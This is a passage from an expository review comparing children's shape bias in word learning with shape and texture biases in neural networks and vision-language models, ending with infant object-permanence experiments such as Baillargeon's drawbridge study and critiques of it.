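Paul Bloom proposes instead that children take nouns to refer to kinds of object and use shape as evidence of the kind. Things that share a biological structure or an intended function tend to share a shape, so shape is usually good evidence, but better evidence can override it. This explanation accounts more naturally for the paint tool and for children's use of shape when they are asked about kinds without hearing a new name.

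The main question is whether the shape bias is specific to naming. Diesendruck and Bloom's results are awkward for the strict form of the attentional account, which links nouns directly to shape. Its defenders could reply that children have also learned to associate phrases like "the same kind" with shape, because they have heard them used about things of similar shape. But that reply would make the account much harder to test. The two explanations could also both be partly right, because a child could learn from early nouns that shape is good evidence of kind. Experiments that change what children learn are the best way to find out what learning contributes.

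### Teaching toddlers to attend to shape

In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) taught object names to 17-month-olds, who are too young to extend names systematically by shape. Once a week for seven weeks, eight children played with pairs of objects called "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". The objects in each pair had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The experimenter named each at least ten times during five minutes of play. Halfway through, the experimenter showed them an object of a different shape and said it was not, for example, a zup. Eight other children had no training.

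In the eighth week, the trained children extended the four names to new objects of the right shape 88% of the time, compared with 36% for the untrained group and 33% expected from guessing. A week later, the experimenter gave the children new names for objects in shapes they had never seen. The trained children still chose the shape match 70% of the time, compared with 34% for the untrained group, which suggests they had learned more than what a zup looks like. According to their parents, the trained children had also gained an average of 41 object names over the eight weeks, while the untrained children had gained 14. The groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

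Parents who had watched the sessions might have started naming more things at home. A second experiment controlled for this by giving three groups of eight children similar experiences over six weekly sessions. One group received the original training. Another heard four names for pairs that matched in colour or in texture. The third played with the same-shape pairs but heard no names for them.

All three groups learned the categories they were shown, but only the children who had heard names for same-shape pairs extended new names for new objects by shape. They did so 65% of the time, while the other groups stayed at 32% and 34%. The children who had heard these names also learned object names faster. The group without names had still noticed the shapes. When the experimenter named one of the familiar toys for the first time, these children extended the name by shape 62% of the time, but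 they did not do this with unfamiliar objects.

The size of the vocabulary effect is uncertain because each group had only eight children and parents' checklists are a rough measure of vocabulary. Kucker and colleagues cite two later training studies that also sped up noun learning. The experiments show that a few weeks of naming can produce the bias early, but not what the children learned. Children would make the same choices whether they had learned that names go with shape or that names pick out kinds and shape shows the kind. Smith and colleagues also leave open whether children must already perceive shape as a separate property for the training to work, or whether the training creates that ability.

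### Learned overhypotheses

The children had made two generalisations, that zups have a certain shape and that things with the same name have the same shape, whatever the name. The second is what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis, a generalisation about generalisations. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, argue that some overhypotheses must be innate but that learners can acquire the rest, including the shape bias, by ordinary probabilistic inference.

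A simplified case shows why this can take so few examples. Suppose a child is deciding between two expectations. Under the "shape" expectation, two things with the same name match in shape with probability 0.7 and in colour with probability 0.3, independently of each other. Under the "colour" expectation, the numbers are the other way round. The child then sees two zups that match in shape but not in colour. The probability of this is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ under the first expectation and $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ under the second, so the pair favours shape by a factor of about 5.4. Four such pairs give

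$$\left(\frac{0.49}{0.09}\right)^4 \approx 880$$

A child who began with no preference should now be more than 99.8% sure of shape. Even one who began by thinking colour 100 times more likely should now favour shape by nearly nine to one. The toddlers in the training study saw exactly four such named pairs. Without names, the pairs would give no evidence about whether names go with shape or colour, which fits the failure of the group that heard no names. The toddlers still needed weeks of play, so the calculation shows how strongly the evidence supports shape, not how quickly a child can use it.

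Kemp and colleagues' model does not choose between two fixed expectations. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, who rebuilt it, explains that each category has its own distribution over, say, shapes, and that a number $\alpha$ sets how varied the members of a category tend to be. If ten shapes are equally common overall, a learner who has seen a single blicket should expect the next one to have the same shape with probability

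$$\frac{1 + \alpha/10}{1 + \alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ this is 92%, and with $\alpha = 10$ it is 18%. The learner infers $\alpha$ from the categories it already knows while learning what each of them is like. It can do the same for colour and texture, and a shape bias means having a small $\alpha$ for shape and larger ones for the other features. The modeller still supplies the list of features, so the model explains how a learner could come to rely on shape but not how it comes to perceive shape.

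### A dog that knew the names of its toys

Several dogs have learned the names of many objects, and one border collie, Chaser, reportedly knew more than a thousand. In *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012) repeated the dax experiment with another border collie, Gable, who fetched the right toy for 43 of the 54 names his owner said he knew. After ten minutes of practice with a furry, U-shaped "dax", he had to choose one object from each of several pairs. When one was the size of the dax and the other was larger, he took the dax-sized one in all ten trials. He chose the object with the matching shape in only one of eight trials.

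In a second test with a medium-sized "gnark", he chose the medium-sized object over a smaller or larger one in 13 of 18 trials, which suggests he was matching by size and didn't just like small things. After 39 days with the dax at home, he began to choose by texture instead.

The researchers attribute the human shape bias to the distinct evolutionary history of our visual system. One dog is weak evidence for that claim, and Gable's training suggests a simpler possibility. Each of his names belonged to a single toy, so he had never seen a pair of things with the same name and had no chance to learn what such things have in common. A fairer comparison would give a dog the toddlers' training, with several toys of the same shape under each name.

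### Word-learning tests for networks

Researchers have long used neural networks to test whether association alone is enough to produce a shape bias. Cacioli describes early models by Larissa Samuelson and by Eliana Colunga and Linda Smith that learned correlations between names, grammar and features, and then behaved as if they had a shape bias. In 2018, Feinman and Brenden Lake showed that simple networks can develop the bias after only three examples of each of four object categories. The bias also predicted when the networks would start to learn new categories faster, much as in toddlers.

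Other researchers gave children's tests to networks already trained on photographs. The experimenter treats one image as the dax and checks which of two others the network represents as more similar to it. In 2017 Samuel Ritter and colleagues found that such networks preferred a shape match to a colour match, but the strength of the preference varied widely, even between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Alexa Tartaglini, Wai Keen Vong and Lake found in 2022 that networks also preferred shape to texture in such tests, although many convolutional networks rely on texture when naming familiar objects in images where shape and texture conflict. How much a network appears to favour shape therefore depends on whether the test involves extending a new name or applying a familiar one.

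Cacioli's own experiment seems to point the other way. He trained small language models on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which each noun always went with the same shape word while the colour and texture words varied. The models learned the nouns in their training data perfectly but scored between 50% and 52% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. But they had to choose which of two shapes went with a new noun without first seeing an example, which no child could do either. In a follow-up, the models saw one example first, and it helped them just as much when the question was about a different noun. However, training had never adjusted the numbers that stand for the new nouns, so the models represented them all almost identically and could hardly have connected the example to the right one. The experiment leaves open whether language models can learn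 overhypotheses.

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can do the test in nearly its original form. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude using photographs of ten solid shapes in four colours. For example, they showed the models a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked for the name of a yellow cube. In this and two other tasks, the models favoured shape over colour on average, but only moderately and not consistently. The preference was usually stronger with pictures than with written descriptions, but two of the three models showed the opposite pattern when picking the odd one out. In text, the models tended to favour whichever feature came first, so "color red and shape cube" produced fewer choices by shape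 than the reverse order. Children's shape bias also varies with wording, but the variation depends on what sort of thing the word is likely to name.

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, tested five models, none of them among today's strongest, on 90 objects that ranged from familiar to wholly invented. They gave each object a made-up name and altered its picture in up to 20 steps. Thirty adults and the models then rated, from 1 to 7, whether the original and the altered object could share the name. For both people and models, ratings changed most when parts were added or removed or the shape changed, and much less when the colour changed. This ranking alone is weak evidence of a shape bias, because there is no common scale for comparing ten steps of deformation with ten steps of recolouring. The agreement between people and models is more informative, since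 they rated the same pictures.

The models also rated altered objects much higher than people did. By the tenth step of deforming an object or removing its parts, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. One model, Qwen2-VL, gave a 6 to 30% of pairs of entirely different objects. A model can therefore rank changes much as people do and still apply a new name to objects that people would not.

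How far people extend a new word also depends on the examples they have seen. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, reanalysed experiments in which 520 adults learned a new word from one or three pictures and chose what else it could name. After three examples of a narrow category, such as Dalmatians, they extended the word to 1.1% of the more distantly related items, such as other animals, compared with 77.5% when the three examples were different animals.

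Vera then used eight trained image networks to measure how far each test picture lay from the average of the examples. In all eight, people were less likely to extend the word to more distant pictures. An untrained network showed the same relation, so part of it comes from the pictures and the architecture rather than from training. In the best case, a fixed cut-off on distance reproduced most, but not all, of the effect of varied examples on adults. When a network accepted everything within the cut-off, its acceptance rose by at most 67 percentage points between narrow and varied examples, compared with 76 for the adults on the same pictures.

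## Shape and texture in image-recognition networks

Toddlers show their shape bias when they extend a new name to other objects. An image classifier already has a fixed set of names, so researchers usually test it with images in which the shape matches one familiar category and the texture matches another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made such images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. Given an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet assigned a probability of 64% to "Indian elephant" and nearly all the rest to a lemur and a black swan.

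Until then, many researchers had assumed that these networks recognise objects by building up increasingly complex shapes. On 1,200 images whose shape and texture come from different categories, people who name one of the two choose the shape 96% of the time, whereas ResNet-50 does so only 22% of the time, according to Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*

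### The cue-conflict measure and its faults

These percentages are cue-conflict shape biases. If a network names the shape category in $n_s$ images and the texture category in $n_t$ images, then

$$\text{cue-conflict shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither category. Suppose a network is tested on 1,000 images and gives 300 shape answers, 500 texture answers and 200 others. Its shape bias is 300/800, or 0.375. Another network that gives 90 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 900 others scores 0.90, close to the human figure, even though it recognised the shape less than a third as often as the first network.

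A network's shape-bias score can therefore rise because the network has become worse at recognising textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. As they reduced the precision of networks' stored numbers from 32 bits to 2, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell but cue-conflict shape bias rose.

The ratio can also hide a large difference between people and networks. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five of the best networks saw objects with only their outer contour and a conflicting texture. They named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, which gives a shape bias of 0.56. People got 87% right when told to name the shape and 56% when told to name the texture. The same formula would give them 0.61, barely more than the networks, although they were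 far better at both. (Since people knew which cue to name, 0.61 isn't a measure of their preference.)

The score also depends on which classes are allowed as answers. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 classes, but the standard test considers only a few of them. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", excluding "rabbit" changes its answer to "cat". Kim and colleagues report that convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21% when all classes were allowed, compared with 20% and 30% when the classes were restricted. Based on these averages, shape's share of the shape and texture answers combined was 0.16 with all classes and 0.40 with the restricted set, for the same networks and images.

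Many of the images are also poor. They come from only 160 pictures for shape and 48 for texture, and style transfer doesn't control how strongly each shows. In one image, an elephant's texture makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or texture in images like these and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

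Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture usually fills the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in any network that pools evidence from the whole image. In the original experiment, people also answered by clicking icons showing each category's silhouette. This hint, which the networks didn't have, may have nudged people towards shape, especially when they were unsure.

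As an alternative, Kim and colleagues use separate images for the two cues. They score a network by where the correct class comes in its ranking of all classes. For $N$ shape images, with the correct class at rank $r_i$ in image $i$,

$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

For shape sensitivity, a correct class ranked second contributes 0.5, and one ranked hundredth contributes 0.01. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way. By this measure, a ResNet-50 with basic training had a texture preference of 0.49, which is almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

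Reporting the two sensitivities separately is a clear improvement, but the new preference score depends partly on how recognisable the chosen categories are. The shape images show things like clocks and hourglasses, while the texture images show things like strawberries and brain coral. The two cues also never compete, so the test measures what a network can recognise more than its preference between them.

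### Training data, objectives and language

Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had replaced the original textures, so that texture no longer helped predict the class. The network learned to rely on shape instead, so its usual bias toward texture depends on its training data.

Less drastic changes to the images also help. Burgert and colleagues summarise *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) as finding that the training objective and data augmentation, such as blurring, matter more than architecture. Cropping can matter too, because a small crop may show a patch of fur but not the cat's outline. Architecture still has some influence, and Gavrikov and colleagues cite several studies in which vision transformers favoured shape more than convolutional networks did.

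Generative training, in which a network learns to model images and not only their labels, seems to favour shape as well. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports this for the cue-conflict images, with large differences between object categories. Gavrikov and colleagues note that image generators used as classifiers were the only networks known at the time to match the human preference for shape. Low resolution may explain part of this, as it did for Imagen's human-like errors, because shrinking an image removes much of its fine texture.

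Training with language has a similar effect. CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with their captions, has a shape bias of about 60% in the version that Gavrikov and colleagues tested. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), which used a smaller set of images with conflicting cues, also found a marked shift towards shape in networks guided by language during training.

Vision-language models combine an image network, often CLIP, with a language model. Gavrikov and colleagues tested a wide range of them, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. When the models had to choose from a list of categories, their shape biases ranged from 53% to 74%, well above ResNet-50's but well below people's. These figures describe the 2024 generation of models, which their developers have since replaced several times.

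Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that adding a language model changes which visual cues the system uses, but the evidence for a general shift towards shape is weak. Of the eleven systems they compared with the image networks inside them, five had a higher shape bias than their image network and six had a lower one. Only four differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Most of the preference for shape could therefore come from training the image network on captions.

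Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% by changing only the prompt, with little change in accuracy. The image network had evidently kept information about both shape and texture, and the prompt affected which one the model used to answer. A single shape-bias score for such a model therefore describes its behaviour under one prompt.

### A visual diet that matures

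Lu and colleagues raised shape bias by changing how images look over the course of training. They gathered measurements of human acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity from birth to 25 years and fitted a smooth curve for each. The network's "age" advances with each pass through the training images, and filters degrade every image to match human vision at that age.

For acuity, the filter blurs the image. The width of the blur, in pixels, is

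$$\sigma = \frac{4 \times (20/600) \times w}{100\,x}$$

where $w$ is the width of the image and $x$ is acuity as an optician would write it. In an image 100 pixels wide, vision of 20/600 gives a blur of 4 pixels and normal adult vision of 20/20 gives about 0.13, which is hardly visible. For colour, the filter mixes the original with a greyscale copy. A newborn network sees only grey, and the share of colour rises to 100% in adulthood.

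The contrast filter treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, each with a certain power. At an age of $t$ months, it deletes every pattern with less power than

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(|t/\lambda|,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern in the image and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the main variants, $\beta$ is 0.0001, so if $C_t$ is close to zero at birth, only patterns with at least one ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power survive. As $C_t$ approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and all patterns are kept. $\lambda$ makes the threshold fall faster at later ages.

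The curve for $C_t$ comes from experiments with people, but Lu and colleagues chose $\beta$, $\lambda$ and the speed of ageing by trying combinations on a small image collection and looking at the resulting accuracy and shape bias. The size of the effect therefore partly reflects tuning. They did not retune the settings for larger collections or other architectures, which makes it less likely that the effect is specific to one set-up.

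Their main experiments used ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34, and three variants of the developmental diet scored between 0.70 and 0.90. These are medians over the 16 object categories in the test, so they aren't strictly comparable with scores that pool all the images. Increasing shape bias somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the variants balance the two differently. The slowest variant advances the simulated age by one month per pass through the training data and needs all 300 passes to reach 25 years, while the fastest needs 75.

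In the variant that ages by two months per pass, a strong shape bias appeared by the age of 20 months. Lu and colleagues compare this with the shape bias of two-year-olds, but the match in timing is weak evidence because the speed of ageing is a setting and the children's bias concerns new names. It matters more that the network's bias outlasted the poor vision that produced it. By the end of training, the images showed every texture in full detail, and the network still relied mostly on shape.

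Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of the three abilities to find out which mattered. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, while acuity alone gave 0.41, not far above the baseline. Earlier researchers had mostly studied blur. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports that, in their work, strong blur increased shape bias, but mixing blurred and clear images, or moving from one to the other, had a smaller effect.

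Lu and colleagues' explanation is that strong coarse patterns carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones add little more than uniform texture. Blurring keeps both, and the contrast filter keeps only the strong ones. But fine detail in photographs also tends to have little power, so the contrast filter removes much of it too. "Contrast alone" therefore includes something like a blur that adapts to each image. Each of these conditions also rests on a single trained network, so the small difference between 0.41 and 0.34 could be due to chance.

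The order of experience also mattered. From about 20 months onwards, networks trained in developmental order had a higher average shape bias than controls with shuffled ages (three networks of each kind), so variety in image quality can't explain the whole effect. The comparison doesn't show that the human order is best, since many other schedules could also begin with poor images and end with good ones.

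The diet also increased shape bias in eight other architectures, including two vision transformers, and in networks trained on ImageNet. It did so under two self-supervised objectives as well, so the effect doesn't depend on learning from labels.

### Edges, outlines and the arrangement of parts

A network can choose the category that matches an object's shape without registering how the object's parts fit together. A pointed ear may be enough to identify a cat, wherever the ear is. Kim and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing how well networks recognised each category's shape in cue-conflict images, silhouettes and edge drawings. Performance on cue-conflict images correlated mainly with performance on edge drawings, and not with performance on silhouettes. A high shape bias could therefore come from sensitivity to short pieces of contour.

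Lu and colleagues tested their networks on IllusionBench, in which each image is a scene that also forms the shape of an object, such as a teapot hidden in a medieval village. The benchmark has 16 shapes and 11 kinds of scene. Small pieces of the image belong to the scene, so a network has to combine information over a large area to find the object. The network with the developmental diet identified 36% of the hidden shapes, compared with 9% with conventional training.

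The same test distinguished between two ways of producing a high shape bias. Networks trained on images altered by style transfer scored well on cue-conflict images but were poor at finding hidden shapes. Stylised training makes texture useless, but a network can learn to rely on local edges instead. The developmental diet appears to encourage the network to use larger structures, although it still missed almost two thirds of the hidden shapes.

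Lu and colleagues also report that their networks outperformed large vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on this test. That comparison is harder to interpret because the models had to pick a single label from a list of 1,000. A model that names the village instead of the teapot has described the picture reasonably, and its answer doesn't show that it would fail to find the teapot if asked to. Newer models have also replaced those tested.

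Visual anagrams offer a more direct approach. Two pictures use the same pieces in different arrangements to depict different things, so a network that recognises both must be using the arrangement. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Doshi and colleagues that used visual anagrams and found that networks differ in how they process whole shapes.

Silhouettes remove texture and internal detail. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) describes a study led by Biyu He at New York University, in which more than 200 networks consistently did worse than people when only the overall shape was available. *Learning from infant perspective* describes experiments in which toddlers recognised familiar things almost equally well in silhouettes and in realistic pictures, but had more trouble with blurred pictures and isolated patches. People probably don't need years of practice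 to recognise silhouettes, which makes the task useful for comparing networks with young children.

### Whether convolutional networks are biased towards texture

Burgert and colleagues reject the claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. They distinguish preference, which is the cue a network follows when cues conflict, from reliance, which is how much its accuracy drops when a cue is missing. A network could prefer texture when texture and shape conflict and still rely on shape to recognise an ordinary photograph.

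To measure reliance on shape, texture and colour, they altered 800 photographs in four ways. Cutting an image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupted its global shape, and shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

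| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Disrupting local shape lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with basic training far more than reducing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, and that this reliance may have appeared to be a texture bias in the earlier experiments.

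But the shuffling was a stronger alteration than the smoothing. By Burgert and colleagues' image measurements, the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in the experiment left about 52% of the texture. Some of the difference between the two columns probably reflects how much each alteration removed. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the squares, which might confuse a network even if it didn't need the original shape.

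Comparing networks with people avoids part of this problem because both saw the same altered pictures. With the smoothing filter, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. So the network depends more than people do on both texture and local shape. The results are evidence against texture being its only or main cue, but they don't show that it uses texture as people do.

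People also did almost as well with the 3-by-3 shuffle as with intact photographs. When a picture is clear, a few recognisable parts are often enough for them too. An experiment like this can't show whether people can use the overall arrangement when the parts are uninformative. Silhouettes and hidden shapes test that ability.

The table supports the view that training matters more than a fixed architectural bias. Modern training more than doubled the ResNet-50's score under local disruption, to about the level of the vision transformer, and CLIP came close to people in every column. Architecture may still matter, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two families of compact convolutional networks, kept only 24% and 22% of their accuracy under local disruption despite modern training. The subject matter of the images also has an effect. Burgert and colleagues found that removing texture did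 much more damage in networks trained from scratch on satellite and aerial images, where categories such as fields are defined largely by texture.

### Steering networks towards human spatial frequencies

If the coarse structure of an image conveys shape, training a network to use the same level of detail as people might make its representations more human. Spatial frequency measures this detail as the number of light-dark cycles across an image. Earlier experiments found that people recognise objects mainly by a narrow middle band of spatial frequencies, called the "human channel". Noise in that band severely disrupts recognition, while coarser or finer noise has little effect.

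Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, first examined networks trained to match recordings from human visual areas. These networks were harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image calculated to cause an error. Networks that relied more on the human channel, between 28 and 56 cycles per image, were more robust (rank correlation 0.98). Reliance on the coarsest patterns, below 3.5 cycles, also correlated with robustness (0.87).

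They then tried to produce the same reliance directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they kept one frequency band intact and scrambled the positions of the wave patterns outside it, so that only the chosen band carried usable structure. The networks shifted towards the chosen bands, but those steered towards the human channel became less robust than the baseline, and more scrambling made them worse. Steering towards coarse patterns brought at most modest gains, even though it changed the networks' reliance on frequency much more than training on brain recordings had.

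Steering also did little, if anything, to make the networks' representations more human-like, as measured by how closely the pattern of similarities between images inside the networks matched the pattern in human visual areas. Shao and colleagues conclude that human-like use of frequencies is probably a by-product of learning human-like representations rather than what makes the networks robust.

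This doesn't contradict the findings on the developmental diet. Lu and colleagues removed weak patterns from every image early in training and gradually restored them, while Shao and colleagues scrambled a fixed share of the images. The networks trained on the developmental diet also became more robust, with 39% accuracy under one standard attack, compared with 11% for the baseline. But the steering experiments make it risky to infer that a network has human-like representations because it uses human-like visual information. The same caution applies to a high shape bias, which measures only how a network chooses between two cues, not how it represents everything else.

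### Learning shape from several views

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from separate photographs, each showing an object from one side. A child who walks around a chair sees its outline change while the chair stays the same, so no single outline fully shows the chair's shape. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* suggests that seeing objects from several sides provides much of the information about shape that single photographs lack.

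Relating one view to another may favour shape because a network has to account for how the image changes with the viewpoint. Texture can also help, since a patch of wood grain remains recognisable from another angle. Success at three-dimensional perception therefore doesn't imply a high cue-conflict shape bias. A network could represent a chair's form accurately and still rely on texture when classifying a chair covered in elephant skin.

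Researchers have begun to combine changing views with a developing visual system. *Computational origins of shape perception* studies what networks need at the start to develop newborn-like shape perception. It uses artificial retinas modelled on biological ones, but these retinas do not mature. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* describes self-supervised networks that begin with infant-like visual input and then move to standard training, with video frames kept in their natural order. When trained on videos centred on objects or recorded by cameras on infants' heads, these networks recognised objects and perceived depth better than standard self-supervised networks, including on images unlike those in training.

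## Object permanence in infants and newborn chicks

Object permanence is the expectation that an object continues to exist, and moves continuously, while it is out of sight. When a ball rolls behind a sofa, an adult assumes that it still exists, that it can come out at the far end only by crossing the space in between, and that it is near where it stopped. Someone can hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, a person may be sure that the ball still exists but forget which end of the sofa it went behind. An infant might also treat the ball that comes out as the same ball without supposing that it existed in the meantime. Moore and Meltzoff (2009) separate identity from permanence in this way and argue that permanence develops later.

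Following a visible ball doesn't require object permanence, because the image shows where the ball is at every moment. Even after the ball disappears, an infant's eyes may keep moving in the same direction. The infant could just be continuing the earlier eye movement, even though it looks like expectation.

### Piaget's search tasks

The psychologist Jean Piaget covered attractive toys with a cloth while infants watched. Until about nine months, the infants did not try to lift the cloth, although they could lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that for a young infant, an object stops existing when it goes out of sight. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) describes his six stages in the development of object permanence. Infants begin to search for hidden objects in the fourth stage. In the fifth, they can follow an object that they see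 move between hiding places, and in the sixth, they can account for moves they did not see.

Memory for location causes errors even after infants begin searching for hidden objects. Nine-month-olds who have found a toy in one place often search there again after watching someone hide it in another. Yet infants as young as eight months look longer when someone retrieves an object from the wrong place in looking-time experiments, according to *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*.

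An infant who doesn't search for a toy hidden under a cloth may not know that the toy still exists, or may be unable to combine the actions needed to get it. The infant has to lift the cloth in order to reach the toy, and Piaget's observations suggest that infants begin to combine actions like this at about nine months. In the 1960s and 1970s, Thomas Bower tried tasks without manual search, such as checking whether infants look ahead to where a moving object should reappear. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) reports that other researchers found confounds in these experiments or could not replicate them. Piaget could also explain many of the results as infants continuing or repeating an action.

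### The drawbridge experiment

Baillargeon and colleagues wanted a test that no infant could pass by continuing a movement. They seated 21 infants, averaging five months and 12 days old, in front of a wooden screen hinged to the floor. The screen started flat, pointing towards the infant, rotated 180 degrees up and away like a drawbridge, and then returned. The experimenters repeated this until the infant's looking time over three trials had fallen to at most half its initial level, which usually took about seven trials.

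They then placed a yellow box behind the screen, in its path, and showed the infants two alternating events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees as if the box had gone, then returned to reveal the box in the same place. A one-way mirror let the experimenters switch unnoticed to an identical display without a box. Each trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, and the observers who timed the looking could not see the events.

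The infants looked longer at the impossible event in all three pairs of trials. For another 22 infants, the box stood to one side of the screen's path, so both rotations were possible. These infants had no overall preference, although those who saw the full rotation first looked longer at it in the first pair. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) repeated the main result in four-and-a-half-month-olds and in three-and-a-half-month-olds who habituated quickly.

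### From longer looking to an expectation of permanence

The argument from these looking times has four premises:

1. Infants look longer at events that surprise them.
2. The full rotation will surprise an infant who expects the box to be in the same place behind the screen and expects solid things not to pass through each other.
3. An infant without these expectations attends only to the screen. The full rotation is familiar from the earlier trials and the shorter one is new, so this infant should look longer at the shorter one.
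4. Infants looked longer at the full rotation when the box was in the way, but had no overall preference when it was not.

The best explanation, on this argument, is that the infants expected the box to persist. Since they also needed to remember its location and to know something about solidity, success is evidence for all of these at once, while failure could have several causes. (Researchers have given video networks similar tests, with prediction error in place of looking time.)

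The drawbridge experiment reveals little about continuous motion because the box never moves. In another experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe, five-and-a-half-month-olds watched a toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half, but the rabbit never appeared in the window. Infants looked longer when the rabbit was tall enough that it should have appeared. They looked equally long at tall and short rabbits if they had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen. Seeing two rabbits suggested how one could disappear and another emerge without either passing the window. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, also found that infants of 6 and 10 months infer a connected, unobstructed path for an object moving out of sight.

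### Novelty and familiarity

The argument is weak where it assumes that an infant without object permanence would prefer the new rotation. Infants prefer something new only after they have looked at the old thing for long enough. In one experiment that Margoni and colleagues cite, three-and-a-half-month-olds preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds of exposure and a new one after 30. An infant who was still taking in the rotating screen might look longer at the full rotation because it was familiar.

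Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, turned this objection into a model. Looking time starts from a general level $L$. The model adds $C_S$ if the screen's rotation has changed since habituation and subtracts it if not, and does the same with $C_B$ for the presence of the box. It adds $P$ if the event is impossible and subtracts it if it is possible. In the drawbridge experiment, this gives

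$$T_{\text{impossible}} = L - C_S + C_B + P$$

$$T_{\text{possible}} = L + C_S + C_B - P$$

$$T_{\text{impossible}} - T_{\text{possible}} = 2P - 2C_S$$

Longer looking at the impossible event could therefore come from surprise ($P > 0$) or from a preference for the familiar rotation ($C_S < 0$).

To separate the two, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events: the full rotation without a box, the full rotation through a box, or the short rotation up to a box. Every infant then saw all three events and a short rotation without a box. Changes in the screen and box helped explain looking times, but impossibility explained almost nothing more ($p = 0.92$). The 12 infants who had the original kind of habituation looked at the impossible event for an average of 13.9 seconds and at the possible one for 18.7 seconds, though the difference was not reliable. In a second experiment,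 infants with fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar rotation.

This is a serious failure to replicate, but it rests on only 12 infants, who each saw each event once. Bogartz and colleagues suggest that the 1985 sample happened to contain more infants who preferred the familiar rotation. They classed five of their own 12 infants this way, and those five did look longer at the impossible event. However, they based the classification on the same looking times it was meant to explain, so this is weak support, even though a separate test suggested that the infants differed by more than chance.

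### Replies and replications

Defenders can use the same model to reply. With the box out of the screen's path, both events are possible and the difference reduces to $-2C_S$. A preference for the familiar rotation strong enough to explain the main result should therefore also have appeared in the control experiment. It appeared only in the first pair of trials, and only in infants who saw the full rotation first. Proponents of the familiarity account can still attribute this to a difference between the two samples, but they have to assume that difference.

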